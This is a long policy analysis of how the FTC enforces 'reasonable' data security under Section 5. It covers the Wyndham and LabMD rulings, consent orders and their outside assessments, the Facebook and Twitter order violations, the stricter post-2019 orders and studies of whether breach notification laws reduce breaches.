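HIPAA requires hospitals to analyse their security risks, but no general federal law requires the same of a retailer or a software company. The FTC has partly filled this gap by using a 1914 statute and deciding case by case what "reasonable" security means. It has mostly accused companies of omitting cheap, well-known safeguards. It has sometimes also accused them of having no proper security programme or failing to look for risks, but almost always alongside concrete technical failings.

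### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, which gives the agency two grounds for a data-security case.

A deception case concerns what a company told its customers. An online shop that promises to encrypt card numbers but stores them in plain text has deceived its customers if the promise was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone stole the numbers. But a company that made no promises about security can't be accused of breaking them, which is also true under California's SB 53.

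Unfairness doesn't depend on promises. Since 1994 the act has allowed the FTC to declare a practice unfair only if

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The test grew out of a dispute over the agency's power. *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a federal appeals court decision from the Eleventh Circuit, recounts how the FTC tried in 1978 to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. In response, Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. The FTC then set out the test's three requirements in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote them into the statute.

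In data-security cases the second requirement is usually easy to meet, because customers can't inspect a company's servers. The other two require comparing costs and benefits. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit listed factors for this comparison, including the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security, and what stronger security would cost consumers. Learned Hand's formula for negligence uses much the same terms, and the Eleventh Circuit concluded that the FTC had taken its standard from negligence law.

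Unlike a negligence plaintiff, the FTC can act when an injury is likely but has not yet happened. But a missing risk assessment is unfair only if the omission causes substantial harm or makes it likely, whereas under HIPAA the omission alone is a violation. Unfairness therefore falls somewhere between process-based and outcome-based liability.

In a 2014 statement quoted in Becker's *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* (2020), the FTC said that reasonable security depends on how much consumer data a company holds, how sensitive the data is, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of tools that would improve security. According to Becker, the agency's early cases relied on deception, so companies in effect wrote the rules that the FTC enforced. Later cases relied increasingly on unfairness, which let the agency apply its own standard.

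### From a breach to a settlement

A case usually begins when the FTC learns of a breach from the news or a tip. Its staff investigate, and can demand documents from the company and others. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" the company is breaking the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. The company can then accept a consent order without admitting liability.

A company that refuses to settle may have to defend itself before an administrative law judge within the agency. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, who voted for the complaint, and the company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can instead sue in federal district court.

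Few companies litigate a data-security case to the end. Becker counts seventy such cases between 1995 and early 2020, and all but LabMD's ended when the company settled or the FTC dropped the case. Wyndham and the router maker D-Link obtained court rulings before their cases ended.

Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, blames the FTC's procedure. A private plaintiff normally has to persuade a judge that the claim is plausible before demanding the other side's documents, but the FTC can run a costly investigation before any judge sees the case. The internal appeal is also discouraging, because the commissioners tend to side with their own staff. Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, observed in 2013 that they had done so in every such appeal for nearly twenty years, reversing the judge whenever the company had won.

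Settling is also cheap at first, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek fines if the company later breaks the settlement order, and in 2018 these could reach $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation. Most companies probably prefer a settlement with no fine to years of litigation. As a result, judges have rarely had the chance to define reasonable security, and most of the evidence comes from the FTC's own accusations.

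### What the FTC accused companies of

Isabella Wright and Maia Hamin analysed those accusations in the Atlantic Council's *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (2024). They started with 306 consumer-protection cases that the FTC had labelled "privacy and security", and kept those that rested on Section 5 alone and involved a vulnerability in a computer system or an outsider's intrusion into one. This excluded cases about stolen laptops, careless disposal of records or misconduct by insiders, and cases that the FTC brought partly under other laws, such as those on children's or financial data.

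The result was 47 cases from 2002 to early 2024. In three of them, the FTC objected only to a false claim about a specific feature. The counts below come from the other 44 complaints, many of which listed several failings.

| Failing | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Storing personal data unencrypted | 20 |
| Leaving commonly known or foreseeable vulnerabilities unfixed | 17 |
| Poor monitoring or control of network access | 14 |
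| Inadequate staff training | 12 |
| Too little testing or auditing | 11 |
| Weak or easily guessed passwords | 10 |
| Keeping data longer than necessary | 10 |
| Missing or inadequate written security programme | 10 |
| Giving employees access to data they didn't need | 8 |
| Poor oversight of service providers | 8 |
| Late installation of security updates | 5 |
| No multi-factor authentication | 3 |

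The FTC criticised a company's written programme in fewer than a quarter of the complaints. The true share may be lower, because the footnote for that figure lists only seven different companies. At least five of those seven cases date from 2016 or later, so such accusations seem to have become more common.

The study also lists six of the seven companies under technical failings, such as unencrypted data or shared passwords. It lists the seventh, the smart-lock maker Tapplock, only for failings in its written programme, testing and training, so even in that case the FTC objected to more than a missing document.

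The Atlantic Council does not count missing risk assessments separately; they appear within other accusations. In its cases against the alcohol marketplace Drizly and the software company Blackbaud, the FTC mentioned regular risk assessments together with vulnerability scans and simulated attacks. In 2006 it accused the payment processor CardSystems of not adequately assessing its vulnerability to well-known attacks and not adopting simple, cheap defences against them. In these cases the FTC treated risk assessment mainly as a search for technical weaknesses and gave much less attention to whether the company had a written analysis.

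The FTC typically argued that a security failing was unreasonable because the danger was well known and the fix was cheap. In its case against the clothing company Guess, it noted that experts had warned about attacks on web applications since at least 1997. It told TRENDnet, which sold internet-connected cameras, that free software for protecting stored login details had existed since 2008. In its complaint against Drizly, the FTC cited its 2018 complaint against Uber, which had described similar mistakes.

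These precautions cost almost nothing and greatly reduce the expected loss, so the company clearly should have taken them, even without exact figures. But such cases give little guidance on how the FTC would treat an expensive safeguard with a modest benefit, which is where companies need guidance most.

### Wyndham and fair notice

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they obtained the payment-card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6m in fraudulent charges. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the system's developer.

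The FTC sued in 2012, and Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the unfairness claim. The Third Circuit therefore had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true. It decided whether the agency could bring such a case and left open whether Wyndham's security had been unfair.

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is the victim of a crime. The court saw no basis for this argument. A company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if a criminal caused it more directly, and the statute covers likely injuries as well as actual ones. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets that were slow to sweep up banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket should hardly be immune if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

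Wyndham's other main argument was that it lacked fair notice. The Constitution does not allow the government to punish people under a law too vague to warn them what it prohibits. Wyndham said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC required. That demanding test applies when judges defer to an agency's interpretation of the law. But Wyndham had insisted seven times, by the court's count, that no FTC interpretation deserved deference in this case. It was therefore entitled only to notice of what the statute meant, which it had if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair.

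The alleged facts made this easy to decide. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one, did not encrypt certain customer files, and left some passwords at the factory setting. The court thought the legal risk "should have been painfully clear" at least after the second attack.

The judges also considered what Wyndham could have read beforehand. In 2007 the FTC had published a security guide for businesses that advised against many of the alleged practices. Its complaint against CardSystems matched the one against Wyndham on five points, including weak passwords and poor detection of intruders. The judges thought such complaints helped companies to foresee liability. But they agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use", because a company that signs one admits nothing and the terms concern its future duties. They conceded that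 it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have studied FTC complaints. When they asked whether the agency had ever told the public to look to the complaints for guidance, its lawyers could offer no examples.

The FTC won clearly, but the company had allegedly omitted basic precautions, and hackers had breached it three times. The decision would give much less guidance to a company that had taken most precautions and wanted to know whether it needed one more.

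### LabMD and the unenforceable order

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory with about 30 employees. It was subject to HIPAA and had a security programme that included training, firewalls and network monitoring. In about 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, broke company policy by installing the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer. Other LimeWire users could then download a 1,718-page file containing the personal information of 9,300 people.

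Tiversa, a data-security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its help, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across file-sharing networks. LabMD refused. The following year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

The FTC's 2013 complaint covered far more than LimeWire. It accused LabMD of having no comprehensive security programme and of not using available methods, such as simulated attacks, to identify foreseeable risks. It also alleged specific failings, including outdated operating systems, excessive access to patient data, and not requiring measures such as periodic password changes. In 2016 an FTC blog post advised organisations to rethink requiring periodic password changes, because research suggested that the practice did not improve security. The Atlantic Council reasonably takes this reversal as evidence that the FTC kept up with expert opinion.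 But a company that carefully followed the agency's earlier complaints could have adopted a rule of little value.

The administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. In July 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision. They held that disclosing the file was itself a privacy injury, and that exposing it on LimeWire had been likely to cause substantial injury. They ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme for at least twenty years.

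The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in 2018. It assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's security had been unfair, and considered only whether a court could enforce the remedy. Suppose the FTC accuses LabMD of breaking the order because its programme lacks safeguard *x*. The FTC's expert testifies that every reasonable programme needs *x*, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. Because the order doesn't mention *x*, the judge cannot decide which expert is right, and so cannot find clear and convincing proof of a violation. If the judge orders LabMD to adopt *x* anyway, the FTC can ask for *y* and then *z*, until the court is more or less managing the laboratory.

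The order also had five requirements that were more specific, but the court found them equally vague. It presumably considered even the duty to identify security risks too indefinite to enforce, though the FTC's standard orders had included that duty since 2002. The court suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs.

The decision binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and it did not change the unfairness test. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders. But the argument about rival experts could apply to any duty that requires a good process without defining one. For example, a hospital could make that argument against HIPAA's requirement of an "accurate and thorough" risk analysis if OCR took a borderline case to court instead of settling.

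### Can companies learn the standard from settled cases?

In a 2014 article, the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog described the FTC's settlements as a new "common law" of privacy, a body of precedents built up case by case. The Atlantic Council uses the same term for data security. It finds that the FTC's complaints identify a fairly consistent set of bad practices, which companies can use to judge their own security. It also finds that companies not involved in the cases have looked to FTC orders for guidance.

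Becker replies that companies still lack fair notice, because the FTC has never explained which practices make security unreasonable and therefore unfair. Sperry argues that the comparison with common law is wrong. Courts also publish decisions in which the defendant wins, from which others can learn what is permitted. FTC settlements contain no such decisions and almost no legal reasoning. Even a company that complies fully with its order can't be sure the agency will consider its security adequate after another breach.

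The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, makes a similar complaint in *The FTC’s Flawed Data Security Enforcement Program and Suggestions for Reform*, that settlements have left "little record" of what makes a company liable. Sperry shares much of ICLE's work on this subject, so the two complaints are better read as one argument than as independent confirmation.

Anyone who read the FTC's complaints would know to encrypt card numbers and replace default passwords. Nine of the complaints in the Atlantic Council's study, the latest from 2023, involved SQL injection, an old and well-documented attack in which an intruder types database commands into a website's form. Clearer law probably would not have made these companies safer.

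But the critics are right that a company can't tell from the complaints how much security is enough. The FTC usually lists several failings and says they were unreasonable "taken together", without saying which would have been unreasonable on their own. A company with good encryption, prompt updates and no written risk assessment could read all 44 complaints without finding out whether it was breaking the law.

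### Is a judgment after a breach really strict liability?

Manne and Stout's *When 'Reasonable' Isn't* (2019) goes further, arguing that the FTC's standard looks like negligence but is in effect strict liability. The *Amicus Brief of ICLE & TechFreedom, LabMD Inc., v. Federal Trade Commission* made the same argument in support of the laboratory. After a breach, investigators can nearly always find a safeguard that would have prevented it, and its absence is likely to look careless in hindsight. LabMD's experience gives this argument some support, because the commissioners found its security unreasonable even though it had firewalls, training and a policy against the software that exposed the file.

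The FTC rejects the description, as ICLE acknowledges in comments to regulators. Cooper and Kobayashi (2020), in *An Unreasonable Solution*, criticise the agency on different grounds. They argue that the "reasonable" standard leaves companies unsure when they are liable, and that the FTC cannot obtain relief that would make companies bear the costs of poor security. They propose replacing the standard with strict liability, which suggests they do not think the FTC already imposes it.

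Under true strict liability, companies would pay whenever their breaches hurt people, but the FTC brought only seventy data-security cases in 25 years, fewer than three a year. Health care organisations alone report hundreds of large breaches a year. Many of those organisations are outside the FTC's jurisdiction, but the number suggests that the agency pursues only a small share of all breaches. In 2019 its chairman told Congress that it had only 40 employees working on privacy and data security.

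The companies the FTC does pursue seldom have to pay for the harm. Under strict liability, Wyndham would have owed its customers and their banks for the fraud, which the FTC estimated at $10.6m or more. A first violation of Section 5 brings no fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of seeking compensation for consumers in court.

These facts show that the FTC is far from holding breached companies in general strictly liable. But the standard could still be almost impossible to meet once the agency has chosen a company to investigate. Testing that would require knowing how often the FTC investigated a breach and closed the case because it found the company's security reasonable. The settlements can't show this, since they include only companies the FTC decided to pursue.

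Cases without a breach are also hard to reconcile with strict liability, which requires harm. The Atlantic Council did not count these cases separately, but its selection criteria allowed cases where the FTC had found only a vulnerability. In 2014, for example, the film-ticket seller Fandango and the credit-monitoring company Credit Karma settled charges that their mobile apps had left customers' information vulnerable, despite assurances that the apps were secure.

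D-Link contested the FTC's claim that its routers and cameras were insecure. As Sperry recounts, the FTC did not identify anyone whose data or camera had been compromised. A federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claims because the FTC had alleged "a mere possibility of injury at best". D-Link nonetheless settled in 2019.

Without a breach, the FTC has a stronger case for deception, which it can base on a company's broken promise, than for unfairness, which requires facts showing that injury is likely. The easiest way to show that hackers could exploit a weakness is to show that they already have. The law allows the FTC to act against poor security before anyone is hurt, but in practice it has usually acted after a breach, as regulators have under HIPAA.

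## Did FTC orders and outside assessments change what companies did?

FTC orders made companies write security or privacy programmes, put someone in charge of them and pay outsiders to review them. It is much less certain that the orders made anyone's data safer. The early assessments that became public seem to have tested very little, and both Facebook and Twitter broke their orders while under such review. Since 2019 the FTC has written stricter orders that correct several of these weaknesses, but companies still hire their own assessors.

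### What an order requires

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to keep student records. In December 2021 hackers got in with the login details of an employee who had left more than three years earlier, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The FTC said the breach exposed the personal data of 10.1 million students. It alleged that a vendor had warned Illuminate about many vulnerabilities almost two years before the breach, and that the company had not dealt with them adequately. Illuminate settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

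The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 5 June 2026, gives Illuminate 90 days to set up a security programme. The company must

- describe the programme in writing and name a qualified employee to run it, who reports to the board at least once a year,
- assess the risks to personal data in writing every year, and again within 120 days of a reportable breach,
- adopt safeguards that control the risks it finds,
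- scan its networks for vulnerabilities every four months and run a simulated attack every year,
- obtain an outside assessment of the programme's first 180 days, and another every two years after that, and
- certify its compliance to the FTC every year and report breaches within 14 days of notifying another government body.

It must also delete student data it doesn't need. The order's core requirements, a comprehensive security programme and an outside assessment every two years, have been standard in FTC security orders since the early 2000s.

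Illuminate's history shows why an order has to require more than a risk assessment. If the FTC's allegation is right, the vendor had already given the company a list of its weaknesses, and another list would have achieved little. The order therefore also requires Illuminate to act on what it finds, which many of the hospitals in OCR's audits had neglected to do.

Marashlian complains in *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* that the order imposes no financial penalty. The FTC can seek civil penalties only if Illuminate later breaks the order, but a violation would be much easier to prove than unfairness. The lawyer Megan Gray explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that a court can fine a company for breaking an administrative order without evidence that any consumer was harmed. A consent order in effect creates process-based liability,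 but only for the company it binds.

The size of the fine depends on how a court counts violations. At the 2018 maximum of $41,484 per violation, a company that skipped its yearly risk assessment might owe that amount once. If the court treated the omission as a continuing failure, the company could owe up to 365 times as much for a year, or about $15.1m. Gray thinks people often overestimate how strongly these penalties deter companies.

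### What the early assessors checked

The FTC has too few staff to inspect every company under order, so it depends heavily on outside assessors. After it reached settlements with Google and Facebook in 2011, one of its officials predicted that each audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Google and Facebook orders were privacy orders, which also cover what a company itself does with people's data, but like data-security orders they required a written programme and an outside assessment every two years.

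Gray read the public versions of the resulting reports. Google and Facebook had each hired the accounting firm PwC to assess them and had chosen the type of review, an "attestation", in which managers make statements about their own controls and the assessor gives an opinion on those statements. Managers also chose the criteria. Both companies used customised checklists instead of the accounting profession's detailed privacy framework, although Facebook said it had used that framework as a benchmark.

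The seven points on Google's checklist included a written privacy programme, employees to work on it, a process for assessing risks, and contracts with outside firms that could protect privacy. As evidence, the assessor confirmed that Google had a published privacy policy, trained some of its employees and gave managers a form to complete when a privacy issue arose. The public version of the 2012 report was 22 pages long, for a company with 30,000 employees and products ranging from email to YouTube. A later report excluded Motorola for more than a year after Google acquired it.

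The 2012 report also covered a period when Google was tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. The FTC fined Google $22.5m that year for the tracking, but the public version of the report doesn't mention it.

Gray points out that an assessor can say it "tested" a control when it has only interviewed employees about it. For example, a reviewer might confirm that a company has a strict password policy without discovering that nobody had switched it on. Trying to set up an account with a weak password would reveal the problem. The security expert Alec Muffett, quoted in Gizmodo, compared the assessment process to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

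Chris Hoofnagle, a legal scholar at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion after studying reports on Google and TRENDnet. TRENDnet was a security case in which a hacker found a flaw in the company's cameras in 2012, leading to the exposure of hundreds of private live feeds. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments* reproduces the summary of his 2016 article, which argues that assessments evaluate whether managers' claims are true and that policymakers wrongly think the assessments are as rigorous as formal audits.

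The FTC had redacted the reports heavily, so PwC may have done more testing than Gray could see. An FTC spokesman said the commission believed the audits worked. A superficial assessment also doesn't prove that a company's practices were poor. But if the full reports resembled the public ones, the FTC could not have used them to tell good practices from bad.

### Facebook: a favourable report and a $5bn penalty

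The FTC's 2012 order prohibited Facebook from misleading users about their privacy and required a privacy programme with outside assessments for 20 years. About two years later, a personality-quiz app collected data on the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. Its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the app might have taken data on up to 87 million people.

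The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The story became a scandal in March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee spoke to the press. The FTC then opened an investigation. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5bn to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order, partly by misleading users about their control over what apps could collect. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020.

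Facebook's own rules let apps collect information about users' friends, so nobody had to break in to get this data. An assessor who compared Facebook's controls with criteria Facebook had chosen could therefore miss the problem. Gray cites a former employee who said he had tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade executives to use the company's contractual right to audit app developers. Facebook would have passed an assessment that checked only whether its contracts included that right.

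Two FTC commissioners dissented from the penalty. *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove, 2019) reports that critics considered it negligible compared with Facebook's profits. The penalty was nearly a quarter of the company's $22bn profit for 2018, a substantial sum but one Facebook could easily afford.

The settlement also added new oversight and required certifications of compliance. A lawyer for Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

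### Twitter: a security order and a privacy violation

The FTC issued its first order against Twitter in 2011, after finding that the company had left users' personal information exposed to hackers, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. The order, which also ran for 20 years, required Twitter to protect the data, report regularly on its security and stop misrepresenting its safeguards.

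Twitter was fined for a privacy failing. From 2013 it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to help secure their accounts, then used them to target advertisements. It admitted this in 2019. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150m and accept a new 20-year order. The EFF, a digital-rights group, says the practice misled 140 million users, which makes the fine about $1.07 per user.

An assessor looking for ways hackers could get in would have had little reason to ask how the advertising department got its phone numbers. The FTC could still penalise Twitter because the 2011 order prohibited false statements about privacy as well as security.

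Twitter also had a serious security failure while it was under the order. In July 2020, attackers tricked employees into giving up their login details and took over prominent accounts, including Barack Obama's. The 2022 penalty was not for that attack.

In May 2026 X Corp., formerly Twitter, asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or end it in 2026. According to the FTC (2026), X argued that everyone responsible for the failures had left, that it had built a "world-class" privacy and data-protection programme, and that the order imposed millions of dollars in needless costs. MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026) reports that three senators urged the agency in July to refuse. If the programme is as good as X says, the order may have helped produce it, but X might have built it anyway.

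### How much two famous cases can show

Facebook and Twitter each violated their FTC orders for years, and outside assessments do not seem to have uncovered the violations. The FTC learned about Facebook's data sharing from the press, and Twitter disclosed its own misuse of phone numbers. This is good evidence that a company can obtain the required assessments and still break its order.

The Facebook and Twitter cases don't show that FTC orders usually fail. They are well known because something went wrong, and dozens of less prominent companies have been under similar orders. Some of those companies may have improved their security a great deal without attracting attention, and others may have broken their orders without anyone noticing. The penalties against Facebook and Twitter also concerned privacy, so they provide little evidence about whether security orders stop hackers.

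LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, is a better test of a security order. In 2015 it agreed to pay $100m to settle charges that it had violated a 2010 order, partly by failing to maintain a proper security programme. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because, as Gray summarises her view, the FTC should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor has approved it. The majority evidently disagreed. Its position was safer because some assessors tested very little, and a company could otherwise avoid liability by hiring a lenient one.

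### The stricter orders since 2019

In *New and Improved FTC Data Security Orders* (2020), Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, described three major changes to the agency's orders. The changes followed the *LabMD* decision, in which a court found an order too vague to enforce. The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) counts seven data-security orders from 2019 with these changes. Illuminate's order has the same features and a shorter term.

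| Subject | Typical order before 2019 | Illuminate order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A general duty to run a reasonable programme | The general duty plus listed controls, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication |
| Assessor's evidence | The assessor followed professional standards | The assessor must also identify its evidence and cannot rely mainly on management's word |
| Assessor's documents | No express ban on withholding them as privileged | The assessor cannot withhold them from the FTC as privileged or confidential |
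| Senior managers | Little direct responsibility | Yearly report to the board, and yearly certification by the chief information security officer |
| Length | 20 years | 10 years |

Several of the listed controls address Illuminate's alleged failings. The company must end former employees' access within 30 days, which would have closed the account the hackers used, and it must encrypt databases that it had allegedly kept in plain text. These controls make the order easier to enforce, because a judge could decide whether an account stayed open past the deadline without hearing from rival experts. But like the proposed HIPAA rule, they leave the company less freedom to choose its own measures.

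The new rules for assessors address Gray's main criticisms. An assessor must list the documents it read, the tests it ran and the interviews it held, and explain why they justify its findings. An assessor that had only read the password policy would now have to disclose that. Assessors must also state how many hours each team member worked and, in each report, what has happened to the weaknesses identified in earlier reports.

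The FTC borrowed senior certification from other fields, including securities law, where it believed similar measures had improved compliance. Illuminate's security chief must certify that the company has carried out the order and has corrected or disclosed every serious violation he or she knows of. This makes it riskier for executives to ignore a problem they know about, but does less about problems nobody has looked for.

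Some of the old weaknesses remain. Illuminate still selects its assessor, although the FTC can reject the choice. The company can withhold material from the assessor if it has a reasonable claim of privilege. After the first assessment, it has to send reports to the FTC only when asked. Inside Privacy warns that the limits on privilege may discourage companies from discussing their security candidly.

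The process is also slow. If Illuminate uses all the time the order allows, its first assessment will be due around mid-2027, roughly five and a half years after the breach.

### Shorter orders

FTC orders had no time limit until 1995, when the agency adopted a standard term of 20 years for those it issues itself. It is now moving away from the 20-year term. A proposed order against Illusory Systems, a cryptocurrency company that lost more than $100m of its users' assets in a 2022 attack, would last ten years. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the length of an order should depend on the offence and the risk that the company will repeat it. He has asked staff to review the 20-year policy but has not set a deadline for the review.

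Villafranco and deLorimier (2025), in *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, propose that orders have a standard term of five or ten years, or a term that varies with the case. They argue that long orders are expensive and keep outdated requirements in force. They and their firm, Kelley Drye, also say that violations generally occur in the first few years. The firm defends companies against the FTC, so it has an interest in shorter orders.

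Twitter's case fits their claim about timing but also shows a risk of shorter orders. Twitter began misusing phone numbers about two years into its order and admitted it about eight years in. A five-year order would have expired in 2016, three years before the admission. Shorter orders would be less risky if assessors found violations sooner, which the 2019 changes might help them do.

### Effects on other companies, and the missing data

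Orders could also influence companies that the FTC has never investigated. Solove and Hartzog's "common law" view implies that they do. So does *FTC Should Update Procedural Rules, Avoid First Amendment Concerns*, in which TechFreedom, a think tank critical of the agency, calls consent orders "quasi-regulations" for entire industries. Neither source measures how many companies changed their security as a result.

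There are reasons to expect FTC orders to have a weak effect. Hoofnagle (2018), in *The Federal Trade Commission's Inner Privacy Struggle*, argues that the agency almost never uses its monetary remedies in privacy cases, partly because its economists consider privacy and security injuries too speculative. The agency also has too few staff to detect most violations. The FTC did not fine Illuminate after 10.1 million students' records leaked, but its order put the company under ten years of supervision, which could be a stronger deterrent to other companies.

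Gray and Hoofnagle examined what assessors did, but did not measure whether companies had fewer breaches after coming under order. A simple before-and-after count would be misleading, because companies usually come under order after a breach. Suppose the FTC puts 100 companies under order, each just after a breach, and each has a 10% chance of a breach in any year. The number of companies with a breach would fall from 100 in the year before the order to about ten in the year after, even if the orders had no effect.

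A better study would compare companies under FTC orders with similar companies that also had breaches but where the FTC closed its investigation without an order. There may be enough of these, since Gray cites a 2016 post by Hoofnagle that says the agency closed 70% of its security investigations. Researchers would need the names of those companies, which the FTC rarely publishes, and the dates of both groups' breaches. They would also need a direct measure of security, such as how quickly each company installs updates, because breach counts are as unreliable here as in health care. The same measure could show whether an order led a company's competitors to improve.

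The FTC has done this kind of work on mergers. Gray describes how it reviewed 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012, studied 50 of them in detail with information from nearly 200 businesses, and then changed how it negotiates remedies. It has brought roughly as many data-security cases, and it can demand the assessors' reports from companies still under order. The newer reports should be especially useful because they must record whether each company fixed the weaknesses its previous assessor found.

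## When do process duties change practice, and when do they produce only paperwork?

The strongest measured result for a US data-security duty comes from New York, where financial companies must assess their risks, adopt specific controls and certify every year that they comply. By one estimate, there were about 27 fewer breaches in the year after these rules began. Outside data security, laws that made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals also had a measurable effect, although they didn't prescribe any controls. Researchers detected no effect from several other data-security rules. Comparing the rules gives some idea of when a process duty changes what companies do, but the evidence is too thin to settle which features matter most.

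### A security duty combined with breach notification

Most US data-security duties operate alongside a breach notification law, which requires a company to tell people when it loses their data. California's took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. These laws don't require any particular level of security, but legislators hoped companies would invest in security to avoid the embarrassment of a public breach.

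Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, asked whether notification works better when combined with management-based rules. The study covers 2,107 US breaches from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 810 were in health care and finance, which already had security duties under HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial data. The other 1,297 were in industries that mostly had no such duties. Reported breaches rose as states adopted notification laws, then began to fall in about mid-2008. The number of breaches reported per month fell by 0.15 each month in health care and finance, roughly a quarter as fast as in the other industries, where it fell by about 0.59.

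Thaw interprets the slower decline as a sign of success because, if all companies had the same incentive to improve, those that were already fairly secure would have had less room to do so. On this reasoning, combining management-based rules with notification laws may be up to four times as effective as notification laws alone. The combination also seems to work better than management-based rules alone, since breaches in health care and finance still fell after the notification laws took effect.

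Both conclusions are shaky. The figure of four compares two rates of decline, so it doesn't mean the combination prevents four times as many breaches. Breaches in health care and finance would also have fallen slowly if the earlier duties had achieved nothing and these industries were slow to improve. Their decline is too small to distinguish reliably from no decline (p = 0.12). Part of the reason may be that federal law began requiring health care organisations to report large breaches in September 2009, which would have raised the number of reported breaches midway through the period. The ratio also changed when Thaw assumed a different start for the decline, but breaches in health care and finance always fell more slowly.

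The fitted trends imply that monthly breaches fell from about 27 to 10 in the other industries and from about 14 to 10 in health care and finance. The percentage drop was a little over twice as large in the other industries. By the end of 2010, health care and finance had about as many reported breaches as all the other industries combined. That could be because they hold more sensitive data, but one would not expect it if their security had been much better.

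The study's 2008 and 2009 interviews with the security chiefs of nine large organisations are more informative about how rules change practice. Five of the nine brought up notification laws without being asked. One health care organisation had encrypted 40,000 laptops very quickly because the laws exempt encrypted data. A security chief in health care complained that the money had moved to encryption ("If it moves, encrypt it") whether or not anyone used the data.

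HIPAA gave security chiefs more influence, because senior managers needed their judgement about what was reasonable. But because "reasonable" was vague, they found it harder to justify a larger budget. One said that the FTC's case against the owner of the retailer TJ Maxx had helped win an internal argument about security practices. Nine people are too few to represent American business, and security chiefs have an interest in rules that rely on their discretion. Still, their accounts suggest that a narrow rule can change one practice quickly, while a broad rule gives experts more authority but not necessarily a larger budget.

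### Notification laws on their own

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) tested the effect of notification laws alone. States adopted these laws in different years, so the study could compare changes in states that had just passed one with changes elsewhere. It used annual data for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019 (765 observations).

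Researchers found that the state laws had no significant effect on the number of breaches or records lost. The result was the same for outside hacks and employee errors, and for laws that let individuals sue. Reported identity theft fell by about 5% after states adopted the laws between 2005 and 2010, but it did not change significantly over the full 15 years.

Vaaler and Greenwood overstate their precision when they describe these as precise estimates of zero. Their central estimate is a 4% fall in breaches, but the margin of error runs from a 24% fall to a 21% rise. For records lost, it runs from a 70% fall to more than a fourfold rise. They treat an effect as meaningful only if it exceeds 36% of the normal variation in the data. By that test, a law could cut lost records by 80% and still count as having no meaningful effect.

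The comparison between states may also hide a real effect. A notification law protects a state's residents wherever the company is based, so a national retailer had to comply with California's law from 2003. If the retailer improved its security everywhere, breaches would have fallen in states with and without laws, and the improvement would have looked like a general trend over time. This could explain why the result differs from the security chiefs' accounts of rapid encryption. Studies of breach trends also contradict one another, and Avanzi, Tan and colleagues suggest in *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency* that inconsistent data collection and reporting are part of the reason.

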